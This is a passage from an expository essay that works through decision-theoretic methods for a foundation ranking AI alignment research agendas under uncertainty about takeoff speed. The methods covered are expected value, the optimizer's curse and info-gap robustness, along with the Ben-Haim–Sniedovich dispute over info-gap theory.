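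The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the mistake to the paper's simulation. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. If the foundation's three agendas had true values of 3, 5 and 7, and the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the apparent winner would be overrated by about 1.1 points on average and would actually be the best agenda 73% of the time.

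The curse also depends on how errors in the estimates are correlated. If the foundation has overestimated how much any research can achieve, all three values are too high together, which has little effect on which ranks first. Positive correlation like this reduces the curse. Negative correlation makes it worse, as when an error in p moves the values of oversight and theory in opposite directions. Setting p too high by 0.1 adds 0.9 points to oversight and takes 0.6 from theory, which shifts the comparison by 1.5 points in favor of oversight.

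The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic, which does not mean the decision was bad. The option with the highest estimate is still the best guess if the estimates are equally noisy, but it may be the wrong choice if some are noisier than others. The inflated estimate does harm when the foundation uses it for something else, such as deciding whether to spend now or save, or judging a research team against the 7.3 points it was supposed to deliver.

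Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before seeing the estimates, the decision-maker states how the true values of such options are likely to be distributed. They then combine this prior with each estimate, giving more weight to more accurate estimates. When the prior and the estimation errors are both normal, the corrected value is m + k(V − m), where m is the prior mean, V is the estimate, and k is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. Noisier estimates therefore move further towards m.

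Suppose the foundation thinks that agendas like these are worth 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. It assumes that the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 2 for oversight and interpretability, and 4 for theory, which is harder to judge. Then k is 0.5 for oversight and interpretability and 0.2 for theory.

| Agenda | Estimate | Corrected value | Share before | Share after |
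|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 7.3 | 5.65 | 54% | 47% |
| Interpretability | 4.7 | 4.35 | 22% | 28% |
| Theory | 4.8 | 4.16 | 23% | 25% |

Oversight stays first but loses 1.65 points, and interpretability overtakes theory. The shares, again calculated with square-root returns, become more even. A funder who divides a budget therefore needs the correction even when the leading agenda is clear, because the shares depend on the sizes of the values, not just their order.

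If the prior is right, this procedure removes the curse. Ben-Haim (2024), in *The Optimizer's Curse: An Info-Gap Response*, asks where the decision-maker is supposed to get the distributions. This is a serious question for alignment research, which has no measured payoffs to build a prior from. The prior mean of 4 and all three error sizes above are invented, and different numbers would give different shares.

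Ben-Haim proposes using the info-gap rule instead. It measures an agenda's robustness, which is the widest horizon over which the agenda still meets the requirement r. In the rule's simplest version, robustness is (V − r)/s, where s now stands for the typical error in the estimate V. With r = 4 and the error sizes from the example, oversight scores 1.65, interpretability 0.35 and theory 0.2. This puts interpretability ahead of theory without a prior, but the order depends on the requirement, and theory would regain second place if r were above 4.6.

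With this response, the foundation counts on r instead of the inflated 7.3, but the effect of selection remains. Among ten equal agendas with equally noisy estimates, the most robust is the same apparent winner as before, and its robustness is overstated by about one and a half units. Ben-Haim also argues that, under fairly general conditions, the most robust option is the most likely to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the probabilities. The worked cases in his 2019 notes require the estimate to be the mean of the true distribution and the error sizes to be proportional to the true standard deviations. The foundation would not need to know the shape of the distribution, but it would still need to know how noisy its estimates are relative to one another.

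### How leverage enters

Writers on AI strategy often argue that some scenarios deserve more weight than their probability alone would justify, because effort achieves more there. They mostly debate how soon very capable AI will arrive, rather than how suddenly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline comes true. Multiplying each timeline's leverage by its probability and adding up the results gives the strategy's expected value, so the dispute is about the payoffs.

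An essay from the blog Multiplier, drawing on arguments by Greenblatt, argues for prioritizing short timelines. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on its risks by then, so each contribution will matter more. Researchers can also choose their work better, because they probably know which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter. The essay starts with the share of important AI decisions expected in each period, multiplies the share before 2029 by 3 and the share after 2036 by a third, and rescales the results to 100%.

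| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The weighting changes the essay's conclusion about a two-year master's degree that would raise a person's impact by 40% from worthwhile to not worthwhile. But the essay says the multipliers may be totally wrong, because they come from a survey that asked a slightly different question. Replacing the 3 with a 2 lowers the share before 2029 from 44% to 34%.

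Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected and probably riskier, but also gives reasons to focus on longer ones. With more time, money can grow, new researchers can train and people can learn more about the problem. The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future is afterward. Forethought estimates that this future is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, mainly because a very early date makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Removing one percentage point of takeover risk on the later timeline would therefore do as much good as removing about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the earlier one.

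Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders differ because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a short time. If takeoff is later and slower, they may also be able to pay for many roughly human-level AI researchers that are still under human control. For preventing a takeover, Forethought favours focusing on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work aimed at the shorter end and funding at the longer end. It expects work on improving the future in other ways to have the most leverage when timelines exceed ten years.

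These multipliers could decide the foundation's ranking. Forethought argues that late takeoffs are also likely to be slower, partly because AI will probably automate software improvement, its fastest way to improve itself, before chip design and chip production. If a point of risk removed is worth 1.5 times as much after a gradual takeoff, the break-even probability between oversight and theory falls from 0.533 to 0.43, so oversight leads over a wider range of probabilities. If a point is instead worth three times as much after a sudden takeoff, the break-even probability rises to 0.77 and theory ranks first at p = 0.7.

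The foundation's payoffs measure how much risk each agenda would remove in each scenario, so they should already reflect whether other people will have neglected the problem and whether researchers can target their work well. Tripling the sudden column for those reasons would count them twice. A multiplier is legitimate for something the payoffs leave out, such as how good the future would be without a catastrophe.

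### Calculation without good evidence

Some critics reject ranking by expected value for problems of this kind. The post *How to think about an uncertain future*, addressed to effective altruists, accepts expected-value calculations for comparing health charities backed by good evidence. It objects to using such calculations for long-term planning, where a precise result can hide how little anyone knows and feedback is too weak to correct a mistake.

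The post draws its evidence from other professions. Analysts at RAND and in the US military found that more computing power did not let them predict the future, so they turned to tools for finding plans that would work in many futures. Banks reformed their methods after the 2008 financial crisis, and the post reports that best practice there now mostly avoids estimating likelihoods. Risk managers assume that any of the listed risks could happen, then compare how much damage each would do and how vulnerable the firm is to it. This spares them long arguments over probabilities that could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

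That history shows what experienced people find workable, but not whether their decisions improved. The banks' method is also hard to transfer to a foundation, which still has to divide its money even if it declines to estimate likelihoods. According to the post, maximising true expected value may be the ideal, and the problem is only with relying on the calculation as a tool.

The philosopher John Broome defends calculating expected value even where the evidence is poor. Mogensen and Thorstad quote his advice on climate policy to stick to expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". Broome concedes that the evidence doesn't determine all the probabilities. He would use them anyway because the theory rests on axioms, which are basic conditions of consistent choice. A standard example is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Broome (2012)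 points out in *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change* that the axioms also apply where there are no objective probabilities. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) admits that there are genuine reasons to doubt the theory, but considers it nearer the truth than its rivals.

Expected value depends as much on how good or bad each outcome would be as on its probability. Broome also notes that maximising it is commonly mistaken for planning for the likeliest future. A house fire is unlikely, but it would be bad enough to justify buying a fire extinguisher. Similarly, the 0.3 chance of a sudden takeoff accounts for more than half of theory's expected value. Broome insists that judging how good or bad an outcome would be is a moral judgement, which scientists can't make on everyone's behalf.

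But the axioms do not determine which p the foundation should use. Two board members who disagree about p can both satisfy every axiom and still recommend different agendas. Broome's argument supports choosing a number and acting on it consistently, but not choosing 0.7 in particular. Mogensen and Thorstad raise the resulting worry that a policy that is optimal under someone's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that the evidence also allows.

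How much this worry matters to the foundation depends on whether it can divide the money. If the true p is 0.4 and the foundation follows Broome's advice with a p of 0.7, it loses 30% of the attainable value when returns are constant and it puts everything into oversight. It loses 5.5% when returns grow with the square root of spending and it splits the budget accordingly. The case for a different rule is therefore strongest when the foundation cannot split its budget.

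## Rank by info-gap robustness

The info-gap rule uses the same payoffs and estimate of 0.7, but ranks each agenda by how wrong that estimate could be before the agenda's result became unacceptable.

Info-gap theory began in engineering. Ben-Haim, an emeritus professor at Technion in Israel, first studied the assay of material (measuring how much of a substance is present) and then mechanical systems, according to the university's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?* Engineers traditionally measured reliability as the probability that a machine would do its job, but Technion's *Mechanical Reliability* points out that new materials and unfamiliar environments make such probabilities hard to verify. In a 1996 book, Ben-Haim proposed instead measuring how wrong the models and data could be while the design still met its specification. He extended the idea to decisions in general in books published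 in 2001 and 2006, and Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* mentions later applications in conservation, medicine, finance and homeland security.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call the approach robust satisficing. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for seeking a good enough result instead of the best one. They propose robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice when nobody can meaningfully specify probabilities, because trying to maximise expected value may then be self-deceptive.

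### The parts of an info-gap analysis

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, builds every analysis from the same three parts:

- Process model: the result of each option in each possible state of the world. The foundation can use its expected values, which are 1 + 9p for oversight, 4 + p for interpretability and 9 − 6p for theory.
- Requirement: r, the lowest result the foundation will accept.
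- Uncertainty model: a set of possible values of p for every horizon of uncertainty h.

Here the set U(h) contains every probability between 0 and 1 within h of 0.7. For example, U(0.1) runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and U(0.4) runs from 0.3 to 1. The foundation doesn't know the true p. It doesn't know h either, so it never has to decide how large its error could be.

The sets obey two axioms. Nesting means that a wider horizon includes everything a narrower one does, so if h ≤ h′, then U(h) ⊆ U(h′). Contraction means that U(0) contains only the estimate, 0.7. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (2001), Ben-Haim treats nesting as the basic axiom and contraction as an additional one that many models obey. In later work, he attributes both to every info-gap model.

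The robustness of agenda a at requirement r combines the three parts. If V(a, p) is the agenda's expected value, then:

ĥ(a, r) = max { h : V(a, p) ≥ r for every p in U(h) }

An agenda's robustness is the largest horizon for which it meets the requirement at every p within that horizon. If an agenda misses the requirement even at p = 0.7, its robustness is zero. If it meets the requirement at every p from 0 to 1, its robustness has no limit.

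### Ranking the three agendas

Oversight achieves little after a sudden takeoff, so its value is lowest when p is as low as the horizon h allows. That worst value is 7.3 − 9h. Interpretability is also worst at low p, but its two payoffs are nearly equal, so its value falls only to 4.7 − h. Theory is worst at high p, and its worst value is 4.8 − 6h until p reaches 1, where its value is 3.

To find an agenda's robustness, the foundation sets the worst value equal to r and solves for h. With r = 5, oversight gives 7.3 − 9h = 5, so h is about 0.26. Oversight removes at least 5 points of risk if p is no lower than 0.44. The other two agendas fall short of 5 even if the estimate is exactly right.

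Suppose the foundation would accept 4.2 points instead. Interpretability then has a robustness of 0.50, so it qualifies even if p is only 0.2. Oversight has a robustness of 0.34 and theory 0.10.

| Requirement r | Oversight | Interpretability | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.375 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.07 |
| 4.2 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.37 | No limit | 0.13 |
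| 3 | 0.48 | No limit | No limit |

A robustness curve plots robustness against r. The curves for oversight and interpretability cross at r = 4.375. Oversight is more robust if the foundation requires more than that, and interpretability is more robust if it requires less. Interpretability does not have the highest expected value at any p, but it is the most robust agenda for requirements between 3 and 4.375.

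At the crossing, an error of 0.325 lowers p to 0.375, the break-even probability between the two agendas. A foundation with a low requirement guards against values of p below 0.375, where interpretability does better than oversight.

Theory ranks low because the rule uses each agenda's own worst p. At h = 0.3, the worst p for oversight is 0.4, where oversight is worth 4.6, and the worst p for theory is 1, where theory is worth 3. But at p = 0.4, theory would be worth 6.6. Theory is therefore less robust than oversight at every requirement above 3, even though its expected value is higher whenever p is below 0.533.

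This result depends on the shape of the sets, and the axioms do not require them to extend equally far in both directions. If the foundation believed it could only have overestimated p, it could use sets that extend only downwards from 0.7. Theory would then remove at least 4.8 points however large the error was, and its robustness at r = 4.2 would have no limit.

The requirement in this example applies to the average over the two scenarios, so interpretability can meet a requirement of 4.2 and still remove only 4 points if the takeoff is sudden. Robustness measures how far p can be from 0.7 with the requirement still met, not how likely p is to be that far away.

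### The cost of robustness

The higher the foundation sets its requirement, the less error it can tolerate. Ben-Haim calls this trade-off "the pessimist's theorem" in his lecture notes. The slope of the curve shows how far the foundation must lower its requirement to tolerate more error. To tolerate another 0.1 of error in p, it must lower the requirement by 0.9 points with oversight and 0.6 with theory, but by only 0.1 with interpretability.

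In *Dilemmas of robustness, opportuneness and informativeness*, Ben-Haim (2026) finds a similar trade-off in intelligence analysis, where more informative claims are generally less reliable. His example is whether, and when, China will invade Taiwan. By the same reasoning, a forecast of a sudden takeoff in 2029 is more informative than a forecast of a sudden takeoff at some point, but a smaller surprise would prove it wrong.

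An option has no robustness for achieving exactly what the model predicts, a property Ben-Haim calls zeroing. The foundation's best estimate is that oversight will remove 7.3 points, but it will remove fewer if p is even slightly below 0.7. Ben-Haim (2016) concludes in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* that predictions are not a good basis for choosing between designs. This goes too far if it means ignoring them, because each robustness curve starts at the predicted value. Oversight is the only agenda with any robustness at r = 5 because only its predicted value exceeds 5.

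Ben-Haim calls a change in ranking like the one at 4.375 a preference reversal. He writes in his lecture notes that, because of such reversals, the theory "does not determine a unique 'rational decision'". It provides a ranking for each requirement, but the foundation has to choose the requirement.

In some fields the requirement comes from outside. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* gives the example of a regulator that insists on a failure probability below one in a million per year. Ben-Haim, who wrote the paper, also observes that stockbrokers may promise to maximise their clients' wealth but later boast of having beaten other brokers, a requirement they can meet without maximising anything. Similarly, if another programme would remove 4.2 points of risk for the same money, a foundation could require an alignment agenda to remove at least that much.

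The 2001 paper notes that decision-makers often go back and forth between the requirement and the option before settling on both. This can help people discover what they need, but it also makes it easy for a board to pick whichever requirement favours the agenda it already likes. For example, lowering the requirement from 4.5 to 4.2 changes the top-ranked agenda from oversight to interpretability. The board should either write down its requirement and the reason for it before anyone calculates robustness, or look at the whole curve and explain its choice afterwards.

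### When an error would help

The true p may also be more favourable than the estimate. Ben-Haim (2026), in *Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory*, therefore pairs robustness with a second function, opportuneness. It is the smallest horizon within which an option could achieve a windfall, meaning a result w well above the requirement:

β̂(a, w) = min { h : V(a, p) ≥ w for at least one p in U(h) }

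A low opportuneness value is better, because a small favourable error is then enough. Suppose the foundation would regard removing 8 points as a windfall. Oversight could reach that with an error of 0.08 in p, and theory with an error of 0.53. Interpretability never removes more than 5 points, so its opportuneness is infinite, the worst possible value.

At r = 4.2, interpretability is the most robust agenda but oversight is the most opportune, so the foundation has to decide whether robustness or opportuneness matters more. The 2001 paper predicts that most decision-makers will concentrate on robustness and use opportuneness for fine-tuning. Ben-Haim says that analysts of health and technological safety usually put robustness first too, and that seems right for a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe.

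Opportuneness can also break ties in robustness. At r = 3, interpretability and theory are equally robust because both meet the requirement whatever p is. Opportuneness favours theory, which could remove 8 points if p were as low as 0.17, while interpretability could not do so at any p.

### The innovation dilemma

An innovation dilemma is a choice between a new option that looks better and a familiar one that is better understood. *Policy Dilemma of Innovation* (Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt, 2013) works through a case involving the light brown apple moth, an Australian species found in California in 2007. Federal and state officials launched an eradication programme to protect crops and trade. Several entomologists at the University of California objected that the moth had been there for decades, could not be eradicated and was doing no damage.

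The paper compares doing nothing with attempting eradication for one period, using figures typical of the dispute. The typical error is a rough measure of how far off an estimate might be.

| Policy | Cost of programme | Estimated loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attempt eradication | $0.09 billion | $0.55 billion | $0.55 billion |

Eradication has half the estimated loss, but it might not work, or it might cause harm of its own. In the paper, a policy's robustness is the largest acceptable loss minus the estimated loss and the programme's cost, all divided by the typical error. Eradication is more robust if the largest loss the policymaker can accept is below about $1.4 billion, where the two robustness curves cross. Above that, doing nothing is more robust.

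The more robust policy may still not be robust enough. If the largest acceptable loss is $1.1 billion, eradication ranks first because it has a robustness of about 1 and doing nothing has zero. But a robustness of 1 means that eradication is sure to meet the limit only if the estimate is off by no more than one typical error. Ben-Haim and colleagues say that a policymaker who thinks the error could be several times larger should not rely on either policy to meet the limit. If the estimate could be off by three typical errors, the loss could reach $1.7 billion with doing nothing and about $2.3 billion with eradication, which favours doing nothing.

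The paper also shows that an info-gap analysis can include probabilities. In one version, the policymaker puts a weight of 0.7 on the experts who think the moth is harmless and 0.15 on each of the other two groups. Doing nothing then has a slightly lower estimated loss and a smaller typical error, so the curves no longer cross, which removes the dilemma.

A funder faces the same kind of dilemma with a novel research agenda. Suppose a new team proposes to have AI systems do most of the work on alignment theory. The funder estimates that this would remove 9 points of risk, with a typical error of 6 because the approach has no track record. It expects oversight to remove 7.3 points, with a typical error of 2. The table gives each option's robustness in typical errors, as in the moth study.

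| Requirement r | Novel agenda | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 6.45 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.65 |

The rule favours the novel agenda when the foundation demands more than 6.45 points, and oversight when it demands less. Ben-Haim argues the general point from two extreme cases. If the status quo is clearly unacceptable, people have to try something else, and if it is fine, they have no reason to risk a change. A foundation that thinks the established agendas would leave an intolerable risk of catastrophe therefore has a reason to fund the novel one. But a robustness of 0.33 is not reassuring, because the agenda misses the requirement if its estimate is too high by more than a third of the typical error.

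A funder that cannot supply such numbers can still use info-gap reasoning. Ben-Haim's *Introduction to Qualitative Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2026) describes a version that replaces the equations with verbal judgements. For example, a foundation could list the assumptions each agenda needs to achieve an acceptable result, then discuss how wrong each assumption could be before the result became unacceptable.

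### Errors in the model itself

The ranking of the three original agendas has assumed that the payoffs are correct and only p is uncertain. The payoffs are the least trustworthy numbers in the table, so the foundation should let them vary too. Suppose that at horizon h, p can differ from 0.7 by up to h and every payoff can fall below its estimate by up to a fraction h. At h = 0.1, for example, p can be off by 0.1 while every payoff is 10% below its estimate. The worst value for oversight becomes (1 − h)(7.3 − 9h), and the worst values for the other two agendas change in the same way.

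| Agenda | Robustness at r = 4.2, only p uncertain | Robustness at r = 4.2, payoffs also uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Interpretability | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Theory | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Oversight now ranks first. Interpretability had been the most robust because its value hardly depends on p, but it exceeds the requirement by only half a point, so a small error in its payoffs can make it fall short. The two agendas' curves now cross at a requirement of 2.95, down from 4.375. The result depends partly on treating an error of 0.1 in p as equivalent to a 10% error in the payoffs, which is a judgement. Even so, the foundation should not choose interpretability for its robustness unless it is confident about the payoffs.

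The uncertain quantity can be a whole function as well as a number. The 2016 paper applies the method to a drilled hole whose outline may depart from a perfect circle, so the unknown is the shape of a curve. The moth study considers two periods and lets the rate at which people discount future losses differ from the assumed formula. This makes every policy somewhat less robust, but the policies' robustness curves still cross. The foundation assumes that an agenda's results grow with the square root of its funding, and it could test that assumption in the same way by considering every curve within a fraction h of that one.

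In his lecture notes, Ben-Haim also allows for a missing piece of the model. He starts from a US Army formula that scores a division by adding up its weapons, weighted by type and effectiveness. He adds an unknown function to represent whatever the formula omits, such as the extra effectiveness of weapons used together. He then calculates how large this function could be, relative to the average score of two equipment plans, before the better plan might lose its lead.

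An innovative plan leads a standard one by 14% of their average score, but this lead is safe only up to a model error of 6.9%. The safe error is half the lead because whatever the model leaves out could lower one plan's score while raising the other's. For the foundation, at p = 0.7, the same calculation gives a safe error of 21% for oversight's lead over theory and only 1% for theory's lead over interpretability.

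Robustness cannot protect the foundation from possibilities that the sets leave out. According to the lecture notes, the sets must include, at some h, a realistic description of the world. Suppose AI progress stalls for ten years and then resumes with a sudden jump. Today's oversight methods might be obsolete by then and remove no risk, while theorists would have had time to finish their work and might remove 9 points. If this scenario had a probability above about 0.22, and gradual and sudden takeoffs shared the rest in the original proportions, theory would have a higher expected value than oversight. Widening the horizon for p would not reveal this, because p covers only the two listed takeoffs.

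i2Insights' *Managing innovation dilemmas* describes info-gap theory as a way to manage "unknown unknowns". An added function like the one in the military example does this to some extent, because it can cover the effects of a scenario that nobody has thought of. But the foundation would have no way to tell whether 21% was a generous allowance for such effects or far too small.

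## Weigh the formal objections to info-gap

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has argued since 2006 that info-gap theory is an old method under a new name and cannot handle the severe uncertainty Ben-Haim designed it for. Ben-Haim has replied, and ecologists have argued on both sides. The dispute matters to the foundation because the info-gap rule, with r = 4.2, moved interpretability from last place to first.

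### Maximin and the radius of stability

In his 2006 book, Ben-Haim called info-gap theory "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich replied in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that the theory's measure of robustness is a special case of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best. Abraham Wald had brought that rule into the study of uncertainty by the 1940s.

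Sniedovich's shortest proof is in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011). It turns the calculation into a game against Nature. Suppose that agenda a meets the requirement at the foundation's estimate, and the foundation wants to know its robustness:

1. The foundation names a horizon h.
2. Nature picks a p from U(h), and always picks the worst one for the foundation.
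3. The foundation scores h if the agenda still removes at least r points of risk at that p. Otherwise it scores minus infinity.

As a formula:

ĥ(a, r) = max over h ≥ 0 of [ min over p in U(h) of g(h, p) ]

where g(h, p) is h if V(a, p) ≥ r, and −∞ if V(a, p) < r.

When the agenda is oversight and r = 4.2, a foundation that names a horizon of 0.3 lets Nature choose any p from 0.4 to 1. Oversight removes at least 4.6 points throughout that range, so the foundation scores 0.3. If the foundation names 0.4, Nature chooses p = 0.3, oversight removes only 3.7 points, and the score is minus infinity. The foundation does best by naming 0.34, the largest horizon at which Nature cannot make oversight fail. This is oversight's robustness. If the foundation chooses the agenda as well as the horizon, the same game produces the whole info-gap ranking.

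Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, also identifies robustness with the radius of stability, the distance from a system's nominal setting to the nearest setting at which the system fails. Mathematicians and engineers have used this measure since about 1960. The proof only requires a change of words. A value of p is "stable" for an agenda if the agenda meets the requirement there. The radius of stability at 0.7 is then the size of the largest set around 0.7 that contains only stable values, which is also the definition of info-gap robustness.

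Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, accepts that an observer can always describe info-gap choices as maximin choices, but denies that the two strategies are the same, because people who use maximin in the ordinary way may choose differently. Suppose the foundation needs to remove at least 5 points of risk and believes that p could be off by as much as 0.4. If the error is no larger than that, interpretability removes at least 4.3 points, oversight 3.7 and theory 3, so maximin selects interpretability. But interpretability reaches 5 points only if p is exactly 1, while oversight reaches it whenever p is at least 0.44, so the info-gap rule selects oversight.

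An observer could make maximin agree with this choice by supposing that the foundation believes the horizon is 0.25 instead of 0.4. Ben-Haim objects that real decision-makers cannot revise their beliefs about the horizon just because they dislike the result. He also points out that someone using maximin must say how large the error could be, while someone using info-gap must say what result is acceptable.

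Each man is right about the comparison he is making. Ben-Haim's version of maximin fixes the horizon and scores the number of points removed, while Sniedovich's scores the horizon and includes the requirement in the model. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich (2022) complains that Ben-Haim's comparisons leave the requirement out of the maximin model and then conclude that maximin is different. His example is a 2008 paper on profiling for crime reduction, in which only the info-gap model had a limit on acceptable losses.

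The proofs refute the claim that the theory is radically new. They also show that info-gap robustness is a worst-case analysis, which Ben-Haim emphatically denied in his 2006 book. This is useful in practice because, as Ben-Haim himself says, algorithms for maximin problems can often calculate info-gap robustness. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, argues that the theory is not even controversial, because anyone who disagrees would have to disprove his theorems. But the theorems only establish what kind of calculation this is. Neither they nor the calculation's origin can settle whether a funder should choose the agenda with the largest safe horizon.

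Ben-Haim's other defence is that info-gap analysis has no known worst case, because the sets usually grow without limit. This does not apply to p, which cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the foundation knows the worst values its table allows: 1 point for oversight, 4 for interpretability and 3 for theory. Sniedovich adds that even an unbounded range can have a worst case. For example, the sine function is defined for every real number but never falls below −1. Ben-Haim's argument is stronger for the payoffs, since research that backfires could increase risk by an amount nobody can bound.

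The exchange has changed little since 2019, when Ben-Haim, in a chapter for a book on deep uncertainty, again distinguished the two methods by the judgement each requires beforehand. Sniedovich's 2022 review repeated the proofs and criticised him for ignoring them. In a talk abstract, *Info-Gap Theory*, Ben-Haim (2025) still recommended the approach for problems in which ignorance and surprise may prevent the best outcome.

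### Everything beyond the nearest failure

Sniedovich's more damaging objection is that info-gap analysis is local. He proves that an option's robustness does not depend on anything much further from the estimate than the nearest failure. Because the sets are nested, once one contains a value of p at which the agenda fails, every larger set does too, so nothing further out can change the agenda's robustness.

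For example, theory falls short of 4.2 points once p rises above 0.8, so its robustness from an estimate of 0.7 is 0.10. The calculation uses only values of p between about 0.6 and 0.8. Theory does even better as p falls below 0.6, but this doesn't increase its robustness. Its robustness would still be 0.10 if theory removed no risk whenever p was below 0.5.

| Agenda | Values of p that meet r = 4.2 | Share of the range from 0 to 1 | Robustness from an estimate of 0.7 | Robustness from an estimate of 0.5 |
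|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 0.356 to 1 | 64% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Interpretability | 0.2 to 1 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Theory | 0 to 0.8 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Theory meets the requirement over more of the range than oversight does, but the info-gap rule ranks oversight first if the estimate is 0.7 and theory first if it is 0.5. Either estimate is consistent with the evidence on takeoff, so two board members could apply the same rule to the same payoffs and recommend different agendas. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be little more than a guess, and Sniedovich concludes that analyzing the values around it cannot show that a decision is robust.

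He gives a similar example about an investor who divides a sum between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated values of the assets are 16 and 14, the most robust division puts 60% into the first. If the estimates change but still add to 30, the recommended share for the first asset can be anything from 0% (at 10 and 20) to 100% (at 20 and 10). With estimates of 16 and 14, the investor is safe against errors of up to about 7.2 in the two values, measured as a straight-line distance. Sniedovich's model puts no limit on how large the errors could be.

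Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not local, because it uses a family of sets that usually expands without limit. He grants that a different best guess will usually lead to a different decision. But in his view the theory does not assume the guess is correct, since it measures how wrong the guess could be before the result became inadequate.

The reply about expanding sets does not answer the objection, because the calculation stops at the first failure even if the family of sets is unbounded. Ben-Haim's question also differs slightly from the one his method answers. If the foundation funds theory, its estimate could be too high by 0.7, with a true p of 0, and the result would still be acceptable. The robustness of 0.10 measures only the largest error that is acceptable in both directions.

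But Sniedovich's objection does not show that theory is the better choice. Comparing 80% of the range with 64% gives a p of 0.05 as much importance as a p of 0.65. If the evidence places p between 0.4 and 0.9, oversight meets the requirement everywhere in that range, while theory fails from just above 0.8. A wider search improves on a doubtful estimate only if the foundation has some reason for its choice of range, because a range chosen without one is doubtful too.

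The objection also doesn't apply to every pair of agendas. Oversight and interpretability both get worse as p falls, but oversight fails below 0.356 and interpretability only below 0.2, so interpretability can always tolerate a drop 0.156 larger. At an estimate of 0.7, robustness is 0.34 for oversight and 0.50 for interpretability, and at 0.9 it is 0.54 and 0.70. Interpretability is more robust at any estimate where both agendas meet the requirement, even if that estimate is a wild guess.

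The foundation can check for this problem before calculating robustness by asking whether both agendas fail when p moves in the same direction. If they fail in opposite directions, as oversight and theory do, the ranking depends on which agenda's point of failure is nearer to the estimate of p. At r = 4.2, the two are equally robust when the estimate is 0.578. The foundation should not choose oversight over theory for its robustness unless it is confident that the best estimate of p is above 0.578.

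### How to measure an error

Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed how ecologists use the theory and named four concerns:

- The results are sensitive to the initial estimates.
- The analysis is local.
- The way analysts measure error is arbitrary.
- Analysts bring in notions of plausibility ad hoc.

Sensitivity and locality are the practical side of Sniedovich's objection. A separate problem is that the choice of how to measure error is arbitrary and can change a ranking even if everyone agrees on the estimate.

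The foundation has measured error as plain distance, so moving p from 0.5 to 0.6 counts the same as moving it from 0.89 to 0.99. It could instead measure distance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1. In log-odds, the second move is more than six times as large as the first. Neither measure is wrong, and the info-gap axioms allow both.

Suppose the estimate is 0.58 and r is still 4.2. Oversight fails at 0.356 and theory fails at 0.8. By plain distance from the estimate, oversight has a robustness of 0.224 and theory 0.220, so oversight is slightly ahead. In log-odds, the distances are 0.92 for oversight and 1.06 for theory, so theory is ahead. The ranking changes although nobody has learned anything new about takeoff or either agenda.

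In this example the problem is small, because the two measures disagree only when the estimate lies between about 0.578 and 0.598. At an estimate of 0.7, oversight leads theory on both measures. Changing the measure also cannot reverse the order of oversight and interpretability, because a value falling from the estimate reaches 0.356 before 0.2, whatever the units.

It is harder to choose a measure when several quantities are uncertain. Oversight became the most robust agenda when the foundation treated an error of 0.1 in p as equivalent to a 10% fall in every payoff. It would keep that lead at r = 4.2 unless the foundation equated an error of 0.1 in p with a fall of less than about 1.2%. Few people would trust the payoffs that much more than p, so this conclusion is fairly safe. A funder who publishes an info-gap ranking should report such a threshold with it.

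Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists applied the theory almost exclusively to uncertain parameters. They typically ignored errors in model structure and dependence between parameters, which can be just as severe. Dependence could matter to the foundation. If a sudden takeoff is more likely than the foundation thinks because AI is speeding up research, the same speed-up might let AI finish the theoretical work in time. An analysis that lets both p and theory's payoff fall would then include combinations that could not occur together.

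### Where plausibility comes in

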